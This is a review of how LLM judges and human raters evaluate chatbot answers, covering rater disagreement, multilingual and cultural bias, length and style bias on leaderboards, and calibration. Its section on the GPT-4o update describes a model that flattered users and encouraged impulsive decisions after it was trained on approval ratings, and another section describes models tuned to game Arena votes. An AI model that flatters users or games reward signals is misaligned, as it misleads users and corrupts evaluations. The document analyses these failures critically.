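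Descriptive labelling suits a developer who wants to know how different users would react to an answer. It can show that a joke offends one group, or that a sizeable minority objects to a text most people accept. However, it needs many raters, and the developer can no longer treat low agreement as a sign of poor work. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior. They object to datasets that follow neither, where vague instructions let raters apply their personal views and a majority vote then hides those views.

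A project can also use the two approaches in sequence. It can run a descriptive survey to learn which standards people hold, then have someone with the authority to decide choose one for raters to apply.

LLM judges do fairly well once someone has chosen the standard. *The Culture Within* (2026) had two LLM judges decide whether answers followed a documented cultural norm. On 105 human annotations, their kappas with people were 0.72 and 0.73. When the judges disagreed with people, they were usually too strict. Checking an answer against a written norm is much easier than deciding whether the norm is a good one.

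### How much a rater's background explains

Some datasets record who gave each rating, which lets researchers test how much a rater's background matters. DICES does this for judgements about the safety of chatbot conversations, and PRISM does it for people's ratings of their own conversations with chatbots.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analysed DICES and two datasets of offensive language, D3CODE and POPQUORN. The three have an average of 81, 33 and 9 ratings per text. The researchers treat each rating as a sum:

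rating = average view of the text + shift for the rater's group + individual difference

No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people who rated the same text. In DICES, none explained more than 1.7%. Pairs of raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and being from the same group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

These results support a common objection to sorting raters by demographic category, which is that the categories predict individual judgements poorly. They don't show that groups have the same average view. If two groups are equally large and opinion is evenly divided overall, the arithmetic is simple:

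share of variation explained = (gap between the groups)²

If 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of the other find a text offensive, a gap of 25 percentage points, group membership explains only 6.25% of the variation in their answers. Guessing a person's view from their group would be wrong more than a third of the time, yet a majority vote within each group would give opposite labels.

Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast when LLMs predicted the ratings. Giving the models each rater's background and having them reason about it left their accuracy on individual ratings at about 59%, but raised the correlation between predicted and actual average ratings from 0.43 to 0.54. Part of this gain may arise only because varied profiles produce varied predictions. Without information about the raters, a model tends to give the same answer for all of them, so its average is close to one extreme or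 the other.

The features of a text often affect its ratings more than the characteristics of the rater do. *Who and What?* compares up to 19 rater characteristics with more than 300 text features across four datasets of harmful language. In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. Text features, such as slurs and negative words, accounted for 5 of the 7 clear effects in one and 11 of the 15 in the other. The remaining effects came from combinations of rater characteristics and text features. For example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores.

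The statistical method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so a result of "no clear effect" does not rule one out. When the researchers divided D3CODE's raters into two halves with similar backgrounds, only about half of the detected effects appeared in both. In another dataset, Hindu raters seemed more lenient towards texts with slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters, but they had also happened to receive more of those texts. A developer who finds a difference between groups should therefore check it on new raters, and assign texts to raters at random.

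In one dataset, attitudes predicted toxicity ratings better than demographics did. People who thought a comment should be removed also rated it as more toxic, which is unsurprising because both questions require almost the same judgement.

### Does a judge give the same verdict in every language?

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five LLM judges the same questions with their official correct answers in up to 20 languages per task, and 25 overall. Treating each language as a separate rater, they found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3.

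Kappa makes some of the judges look less consistent than they were, because it can be low despite high agreement when a judge accepts nearly every answer. The last column shows how often a judge's verdicts match in two randomly chosen languages, calculated from the acceptance rate and kappa.

| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Verdicts that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
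| GPT-4o, reading questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, maths questions | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| Llama 3.3-70B, maths questions | 64.3% | 0.10 | 59% |

GPT-3.5 had a much lower kappa than GPT-4o on the reading questions, but its verdicts matched more often than GPT-4o's did. Llama's results on maths are a real problem, because its verdict on a correct answer often depended on the language. All the answers were correct, so the experiment can't show whether judges accept more mistakes in some languages than in others.

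Consistency was worst in languages with little training data, such as Telugu. Scores from 1 to 5 were less consistent than yes-or-no verdicts. Neither larger models nor special multilingual training reliably improved consistency. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Fu and Liu improved consistency by combining verdicts. But *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports that a simple vote across languages was unstable and did substantially worse than the original judge on two datasets. If a judge understands a question in only three of seven languages, its verdicts in the other four can decide the vote. A method that encourages the judge to give matching verdicts on translations improved both consistency and accuracy.

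An LLM judge can be consistent across languages and still disagree with the people who speak them. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an evaluation in Indian languages where average kappa between people and the LLM judge was 0.49 for comparisons and 0.31 for direct scores. Agreement was especially low in Bengali under both methods. At least one other project in the review used an LLM judge without checking it against people.

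By contrast, *M-GATE* (2026), which tests grammar and translation, found that its three LLM judges agreed with people at least as well in languages with few resources as in those with many. The judges' average score matched the human average almost exactly in the low-resource group, but was about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale in the others. Grammar and translation may have clearer standards than general quality, which would make agreement easier. The study also compared the average of three judges with the average of three people, and averages agree more closely than individual scores do.

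### Why an average human score flatters a judge

Suppose three people rate an answer 2, 3 and 4, and an LLM judge rates it 3. The judge matches the median, while no two people match each other. This doesn't show that the judge is better than the people, because the person who gave a 3 also matches the median.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, compare judges with people more fairly by holding out one person at a time. They measure how well that person agrees with the median of the others, and how well the judge agrees with the human median. On three software tasks, including descriptions of code changes, the best judge from each original experiment did worse overall than the held-out people. Replacing these older judges with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

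On the most disputed items, the older judges sometimes seemed to do better than people. He and colleagues tested whether this advantage was real by putting a held-out person in the judge's place. For disputed summaries of code, the person showed the same apparent advantage over the other raters. This happened because the researchers picked items on which those other raters disagreed, which guarantees low agreement among them but not between them and an outsider.

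The overall score also hides how common disagreement is. Six people rated how well each of 400 messages described a code change, on a scale from 0 to 4. They all gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and their scores differed by at least 2 points on about half.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also holds out one person and still finds a gap between LLM judges and people. Combining several judges did not close the gap, because the combined score moved towards what the judges had in common.

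### Whose views does a judge match?

In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), five LLM judges and people from five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted each community's culture. The judges' scores correlated well with those of Hausa raters (0.67 to 0.80), but no judge's scores had a statistically significant correlation with those of AmaXhosa raters. A single correlation across all five communities would have hidden this failure. Disagreement among the AmaXhosa raters is unlikely to explain it, since they agreed with one another about as well as Luo and Kikuyu raters did.

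Xichangana raters gave nearly all the stories low scores, averaging 24.5, but had the lowest agreement because they differed on the finer distinctions. An agreement statistic can therefore be low even when raters share a clear overall opinion.

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed comparison of raters from the United States and mainland China. The raters saw 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture, each with a question that people from the two cultures might answer differently. For instance, Americans often associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many people in China see it as fresh and reliable. The five raters from each country agreed well with one another, but the two groups' average scores had a slightly negative correlation (−0.12).

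Six LLM judges, three from each country, then rated the same images on the same five-point scale. The table shows how many points their scores differed from each group's.

| Images | Distance from US raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Much of the judges' apparent preference for the Chinese view comes from generous scoring. They rarely gave a 1 or 2, while US raters gave many of the Chinese images low scores. A generous judge will match whichever group gives higher scores, which in this set was usually the Chinese group. With a set of images that Chinese raters disliked more, the same judge could appear to favour the US view.

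Telling a judge to answer as an American helped only partly. On Chinese images, five of the six judges remained closer to the Chinese raters. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of a cultural leaning that generosity can't explain. But even with the most effective American persona, judges gave low scores only 22% to 27% of the time on items that US raters had scored low, so remaining generosity may explain part of the result. Adding sample ratings from the target group made the problem worse.

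The researchers chose many of the images because they expected the groups to disagree about them, so the size of the gap doesn't represent everyday questions. Their recommendation to report agreement with each group separately is still sound. If US raters give an image 2 and Chinese raters give it 5, the average of 3.5 describes neither group, and a judge that gives everything a middling score will look accurate against it.

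LLM judges can do better with a detailed cultural rubric. In *CURE* (2025), an LLM judge's scores on 400 answers correlated at 0.72 to 0.81 with those of trained annotators. The largest disagreements often involved fine distinctions between subgroups (38%) or unstated cultural priorities (32%). Developers could send such cases to people who know the culture.

### Can a judge predict how people will split?

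An LLM judge could estimate that 60% of people would find a text offensive, instead of choosing one label. Developers commonly get such an estimate by asking the model for the percentage, or by asking it for a label many times and counting the answers.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared asking a model for a percentage with asking it the same question ten times, on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. In 95% of 120 comparisons, the percentages matched human disagreement across items more closely than the repeated answers did. Repeated answers measure the model's own uncertainty, which can be low even on questions that divide people.

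Models with extensive training in reasoning did worse on disputed items than otherwise similar models, beating them in only 9 of 50 comparisons. In a small sample, their output usually treated the guidelines as something everyone would apply in the same way, while the output of ordinary models took account of people's different backgrounds. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step helped, so the cause may be training on problems with one right answer, such as maths, rather than reasoning itself.

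Even the best LLM setting predicted disputed preferences between chatbot answers poorly, missing the true percentage by an average of 18 points. The minority made up at least a third of raters on all of these items, so a program that always answered 50% would never have missed by more than 17 points. This comparison unfairly favors the program, because the models were not told that all the items were disputed. Still, developers shouldn't rely on such estimates without testing them.

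Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found similar results for emotions in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. They collected 40 answers per text from each of four models. The spread of a model's answers correlated only weakly with the spread of human labels (0.20 to 0.24), compared with 0.47 for a small model trained on human labels from the same dataset. Statistical corrections closed at most 14% of the gap between the models' distributions and the human ones. However, each text had only three to five human labels, so some of the mismatch comes from imprecise estimates of the human distributions.

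A panel of different models could in theory represent different views. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this with questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the panel's split with the split among a large number of people, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate estimate:

human equivalent = error expected from one person's label / error of the panel

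The error from a group of independent people is inversely proportional to the group's size, so a panel with a quarter of one person's error is as accurate as four people. All 32 model judges together were only as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 people. Adding any number of similar judges would raise this to at most 2.4 to 4.0, because the models tend to err in the same direction about how people are split.

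### Choosing raters and reporting their views

The most direct remedy for a missing viewpoint is to recruit people who hold it. For example, *Who and What?* recommends that women from different backgrounds rate texts containing slurs aimed at women, while less controversial texts may not need special recruitment. This spends the extra money where raters' backgrounds are most likely to matter. A developer can't learn a group's view without asking its members, though no experiment described here tested whether targeted recruitment leads to better decisions.

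Each group also needs enough people. If opinion within a group is evenly divided, the share of five raters who choose a given answer has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of 32 points, so even a large gap could be due to chance. With 50 raters per group, that standard error falls to 10 points. Having the same five people rate more texts measures their views more precisely, but it doesn't make them more representative of a country. Röttger and colleagues cite one project that collected ratings from 641 people for only 15 texts.

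Few projects can afford many raters for every item. A developer could instead use many raters on a small sample to find the topics that divide people, then concentrate later ratings on those topics.

Reporting results by group takes little extra work once the ratings exist. Suppose a judge agrees with 90% of group X's verdicts and 60% of group Y's, and X supplied three-quarters of the ratings. The overall figure is 82.5%, which largely hides the gap between the groups. Developers should choose the groups before looking at the results, because testing dozens of categories will turn up some differences by chance. Because background is only weakly linked to individual opinion, they should not guess a person's view from their category, but they should still report each group's average.

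Evaluators should check a judge separately in each language, using both translations and texts written by speakers of the language. The test set should contain both good and bad answers, since a judge that accepts every answer would pass a test like Fu and Liu's. Where a language spans several cultures, evaluators should compare the judge with more than one group of speakers, because a judge that agrees with English speakers in the United States may not agree with those in Nigeria.

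### When no single answer is right

Forcing raters to choose one label can make a good judge look bad. Suppose raters label 100 texts as toxic or not, and everyone thinks either label would be reasonable for 40 of them. Forced to choose, the raters always label these 40 "not toxic". Judge A labels them "toxic" and gets the other 60 right. Judge B labels them "not toxic" but mislabels 10 of the other 60. B agrees with the raters on 90% of the texts and A on only 60%, although only B made any mistakes.

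*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting raters select every label they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. The researchers tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by standard agreement measures performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by their method. The human data came from forced choices, so the researchers had to model which labels the raters would have accepted. A trial that collected those answers directly would be more convincing.

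Developers can give LLM judges a "maybe" option too, but the judges may overuse it, just as strict prompts and position swaps produced too many ties. Developers should report how often the judge abstains and check its accuracy on the remaining items. Models predict human disagreement poorly, so developers also shouldn't rely on the judge alone to identify disputed questions. People can identify disputed topics in a pilot, and the judge can then send new items about those topics to human raters or report the range of views without picking a winner.

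## Evidence from leaderboards, released products and published guidance

Developers gain publicity from a high rank on a public leaderboard, so they have a reason, absent in an experiment, to learn what the grader favours and produce more of it.

### Predicting the result at equal length

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard that uses an LLM judge. Each model answers the same 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that each answer is better than a baseline answer, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because human raters had shown similar biases in the data the designers analysed.

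This left the leaderboard open to gaming, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It starts with a regression that treats each verdict as a sum:

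log odds that the judge prefers the model = model effect + length effect + instruction effect

The instruction effect allows for tasks that are unusually hard for the baseline. The length effect is

b × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so extra words count for less when an answer is already much longer than the other. The regression estimates b from how the judge's preference for one model's answers varies with their length. Dubois and colleagues then set the length effect to zero and recalculate the win rate.

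Suppose the judge gives an answer a 60% chance of being better than the baseline, which is log odds of 0.41. If the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and b is 1, the length effect is tanh(1), or 0.76. Subtracting it leaves log odds of −0.35, or a 41% chance, so at equal length the judge would probably have picked the baseline.

The correction changed some models' rankings considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. A model from Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell 8 places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%.

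It also made the leaderboard harder to game, as these win rates show:

| Model | From concise to detailed answers, uncorrected | From concise to detailed answers, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

The instruction to be concise or detailed hardly affects Mixtral's corrected win rate, but the older GPT-4 still scores 12 points higher with detailed answers than with concise ones. The gap was 14 points before the correction. Some of it may be fair, because a concise answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the model's target length.

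The correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the shortened answers' losses to their length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of b reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

After the correction for length, the correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's rankings of 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favour long answers, so a close match with their ranking doesn't prove that length no longer affects AlpacaEval's ranking. A judge with no length bias might match Arena's ranking less well.

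The method should still work for newer judges that penalise padding, because b would be negative. But it needs a new estimate for each judge, and Dubois and colleagues tested it only on AlpacaEval's relatively simple English instructions.

### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applied a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, introduced "style control", which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

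log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + effects of length, headings, bold type and lists

LMSYS divided each style difference by the combined total for the two answers. A 20-token difference is therefore much larger between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02). LMSYS then put the four features on a common scale to make their effects comparable.

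Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, while the other three coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. One additional unit of length on this scale raises a model's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 points on the chess-style rating scale. By comparison, only 7 points separated the top two models in November 2026.

Formatting looked more important when LMSYS left answer length out of its regression, with the coefficient for lists rising from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so a regression that includes only one of these features attributes some of the other's effect to it.

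The table shows how five models' ranks changed in August 2024. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Arena later added emojis and tone to the regression and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. The effect of tone therefore depends on the request, so a single coefficient can't capture it.

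LMArena dropped style control from its default search ranking in August 2025 because style had different effects on search answers and it wanted to study them, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. For ordinary text, style control was still the default view on 28 October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

New ways of collecting votes can bring new biases. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each effect to its regression. Favouring the left-hand answer is a position bias, but favouring the same company's models is less clearly a bias, because those models might continue the conversation better.

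Arena also discards votes from conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking its name. The interface hides the names, but a model may reveal its own in a reply. The discarded votes were less than 4% of the total.

### When longer answers are better

Suppose voters care only about correctness, and that longer answers are right 80% of the time and shorter ones 50%. When just one answer is right, voters choose it. Otherwise, they choose at random. The longer answer then wins 65% of the time:

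0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.65

These voters have no length bias, but a regression that includes length but not correctness would still show a strong length effect. Removing that effect would penalise models for giving correct answers.

LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Controlling for more features doesn't solve it, since headings and a friendly tone can be useful too. The opposite error is also possible, because a regression can't correct for a feature nobody has measured.

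A randomised trial could separate the two explanations. Experimenters would write a long and a short version of the same answer, with the same facts and reasoning, and assign voters to one or the other at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run trials like this, but Arena's later analysis of tone was again observational. Until someone runs such a trial, it is better to publish both rankings. The uncorrected ranking predicts which answers voters will choose, and the corrected one estimates how much of a model's lead doesn't depend on the measured style features.

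### The Llama 4 version made for the Arena

In April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the Arena. This was not the version people could download. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference."

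heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta did not point out that the score belonged to a different model from the one it had released.

The site published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version also fell in rank when Arena controlled for style, tone and emojis. In podcast remarks that Willison also quotes, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

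This is good evidence that a developer can raise its rank by tuning a model to voters' tastes. The two versions may have differed in more than length and tone, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from those two traits. The voters weren't necessarily wrong, since some people may enjoy a chattier model. The clearest failure was that leaderboard readers would have expected the released model to perform like the tested one.

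Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address that failure by requiring a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if they differ.

Developers may still test several private versions and release the one with the highest score, but its lead will be partly due to luck. If ten equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Arena therefore marks the score as preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes. New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove an advantage that comes from matching voters' tastes.

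### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

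The checks before release did not stop the update:

- Automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

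OpenAI released the model because of the positive user reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test had a comparison group, but its weakness was what it measured. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and it had just trained the model to earn favorable ratings. A model that learns to flatter users for approval will also do well in a test that measures approval. A developer needs at least one check that doesn't share the reward's bias, such as a set of prompts in which the user is wrong and a good answer must disagree.

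It is unknown how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them and compare how often each version flatters users.

OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The first remedy directly addresses the failure. The case for the second is weaker, because people are more likely to remember testers' doubts that proved correct than those that didn't. A record of all the testers' warnings, including false alarms, would show how far to trust them.

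### False alarms in a product for schools

LLM judges that monitor a released product can also be too strict. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. The judges flag failures such as unsafe answers and poor teaching, and analysts review the flags, only 0.6% of which were correct.

When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a real failure, and the judge catches it but also flags 1% of acceptable messages. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real failure it catches.

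MagicSchool ran each of its 21 judges several times and flagged a message only if every run failed it. It also chose a suitable model for each judge and made the rubrics less strict. After these changes, confirmed false alarms fell by 99%, and the share of flags that were correct rose to 49%. The judges also caught every case in a separate set of extreme failures.

Requiring unanimity makes the judge miss more subtle failures. If a single run catches a subtle failure 90% of the time, three independent runs will all catch it only 73% of the time (0.9³). Testing on the set of extreme failures won't show this, because those cases are the easiest to catch. MagicSchool could check for missed failures by having people review a random sample of unflagged messages.

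The results also don't show which change helped most. Eight judges became better at catching extreme failures. The unanimity rule can't have caused this, since it only removes flags. The new choice of models is a more likely cause.

### Google's advice on auditing LLM judges

In October 2026, Google published a three-part method for auditing LLM judges, and the parts have different kinds of support. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises the method and the published research on biases that Google cites, but mentions no trial of the whole method.

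The first part is to have a judge score the same output several times, which measures noise but not bias. Google suggests that large swings in the scores mean the rubric is too ambiguous, though when a judge compares two answers, swings can also occur because the answers are almost equally good.

The second part is to compare the judge with human experts using kappa or a similar measure, so that a lenient judge doesn't look accurate just because most answers are acceptable. This advice follows from how agreement is calculated, so it doesn't need a trial to support it.

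*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore's AICET research centre, tested 14 models and found them too agreeable, although they recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time. MagicSchool's judges were too strict. Developers should report accuracy on good and bad answers separately, since kappa alone doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict.

One of the third part's two recommendations is to use a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score. Peng and colleagues' trial supports separate requests for long coding logs, but did not test whether they reduce the influence of polished writing.

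The other recommendation is to run at least two different models as judges and look for disagreement, which can reveal that one judge has changed or misread an answer. Agreement is less informative because different judges often make the same mistakes.

Google's list of biases also needs checking against the judge in use, because correcting for a bias without measuring it first could make the verdicts worse. Google warns that judges favour longer answers, but the newest LLM judges tend to penalise padding. Its warning about answer order now applies more to typed decision models than to most LLM judges. The warning about formatting has stronger support, from *Judging the Judges*, though that trial used models from 2024 and 2025.

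### Published tables and checklists

Tables in guides can make old results look like general facts. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) lists a correlation of 0.70 to 0.85 between LLM judges and people, but makes clear that this range comes from earlier studies, varies by task and was not measured in the paper's own experiment. Someone who copies only the range loses those warnings. The range is no substitute for comparing a new judge with people on the task at hand.

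Commey's experiment gives a stronger reason to test advice before following it. Adding general rules to the prompts of two small models improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. In the worst case, Qwen 2.5-7B's score on answering from supplied documents fell from 26 of 30 tests passed to 9. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, but the same kind of change could also make a judge less accurate. Commey suggests keeping at least 100 test examples and rerunning them after each change, and describes the thresholds in the guide as starting points.

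Checklists for human annotation have a similar gap between advice and evidence. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts a 12-item list from business psychology to help researchers spot likely biases in a labelling task. It demonstrates the checklist in a case study on labelling the viewpoints of search results, but a case study can't show how much the checklist improves labels in general. The same gap applies to Elangovan and colleagues' recommendations for human evaluation, which come from a position paper.

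A single piece of advice can have stronger or weaker support than the list it belongs to. For example, the experiment with TOEFL raters supports shorter sessions, but a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect in Beck and colleagues' trial. To test a complete checklist, researchers could ask several teams to design the same labelling task, give a random half of them the checklist, and compare how many planted errors each team's annotators catch.

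## Measuring confidence and correcting scores statistically

Most advice about grading is about improving individual verdicts. A developer can also leave the verdicts unchanged, measure how often the grader is wrong, and correct the final score for those errors. The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on having a set of answers of known quality and on the grader erring on new work as it did on that set.

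### Calibration and how to measure it

A grader is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an analyst groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an example with 100 verdicts:

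| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

ECE = 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 15 = 14.5 points

The grader in the table is overconfident in every group. But a low ECE alone wouldn't make a grader's confidence useful. This grader is right 69% of the time, so if it reported 69% confidence in every verdict, its ECE would be zero, yet its confidence wouldn't help anyone choose which verdicts to check.

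The Brier score detects this problem. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Attaching 69% to every verdict gives a score of 0.214. Attaching 55%, 60% and 80% to the three groups also gives an ECE of zero, but a better Brier score of 0.202, because confidence is now higher for the verdicts that are more likely to be correct.

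### How overconfident are LLM judges?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. They measured confidence in three ways: asking the judge to state it as a number, asking for the verdict ten times and counting how often the winning answer came up, and reading the probability the model gave to the word "A" or "B". The table shows some of the results for stated confidence.

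| Judge | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 |

If the errors all came from overconfidence, the two columns add up to each judge's average confidence. That sum is about 89% for both Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o, although Qwen was right far more often. The other two methods raised GPT-4o's ECE, to 47.1 points with repeated verdicts and 45.1 with word probabilities.

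Six of the 14 models scored below 50%, worse than chance. The scoring probably counted ties or order-dependent verdicts as wrong. If so, the table somewhat overstates overconfidence, because it compares the judge's confidence in one verdict with its accuracy under a stricter standard.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar result on a narrower task. They had four small open models judge whether passages were relevant to a search query, and compared the verdicts with those of trained assessors. On one of the two datasets, Gemma-3-4B's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one.

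The models also had to pick the more relevant of two passages, in both orders. Their two verdicts contradicted each other on 24% to 45% of pairs. In about three-quarters of those cases, the model's confidence was above 0.95 both times, though one verdict must have been wrong. When the two verdicts matched, they were correct 85% to 93% of the time. Checking whether the verdicts matched therefore separated reliable verdicts from unreliable ones far better than average confidence did. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and confidence can be informative in other judges. Among typed decision models, for example, Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant edits flipped low-probability verdicts much more often than high-probability ones.

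Part of the overconfidence may come from asking a model about its own work. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models an answer to a multiple-choice question, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models' confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. A developer could therefore send a judge's verdict back in a new request, as if it came from someone else, and ask how likely it is to be right.

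The experiment probably overstates how much this would improve calibration. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, and three of the four were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have brought it closer to accuracy. They also tested models that were answering questions, not judging answers.

### Does a calibration carry over to another task?

A developer with some labelled answers can fit a formula that corrects a judge's confidence. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 95% (log odds of 2.94) becomes 81% (log odds of 1.47). Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, so it can also raise or lower all the probabilities.

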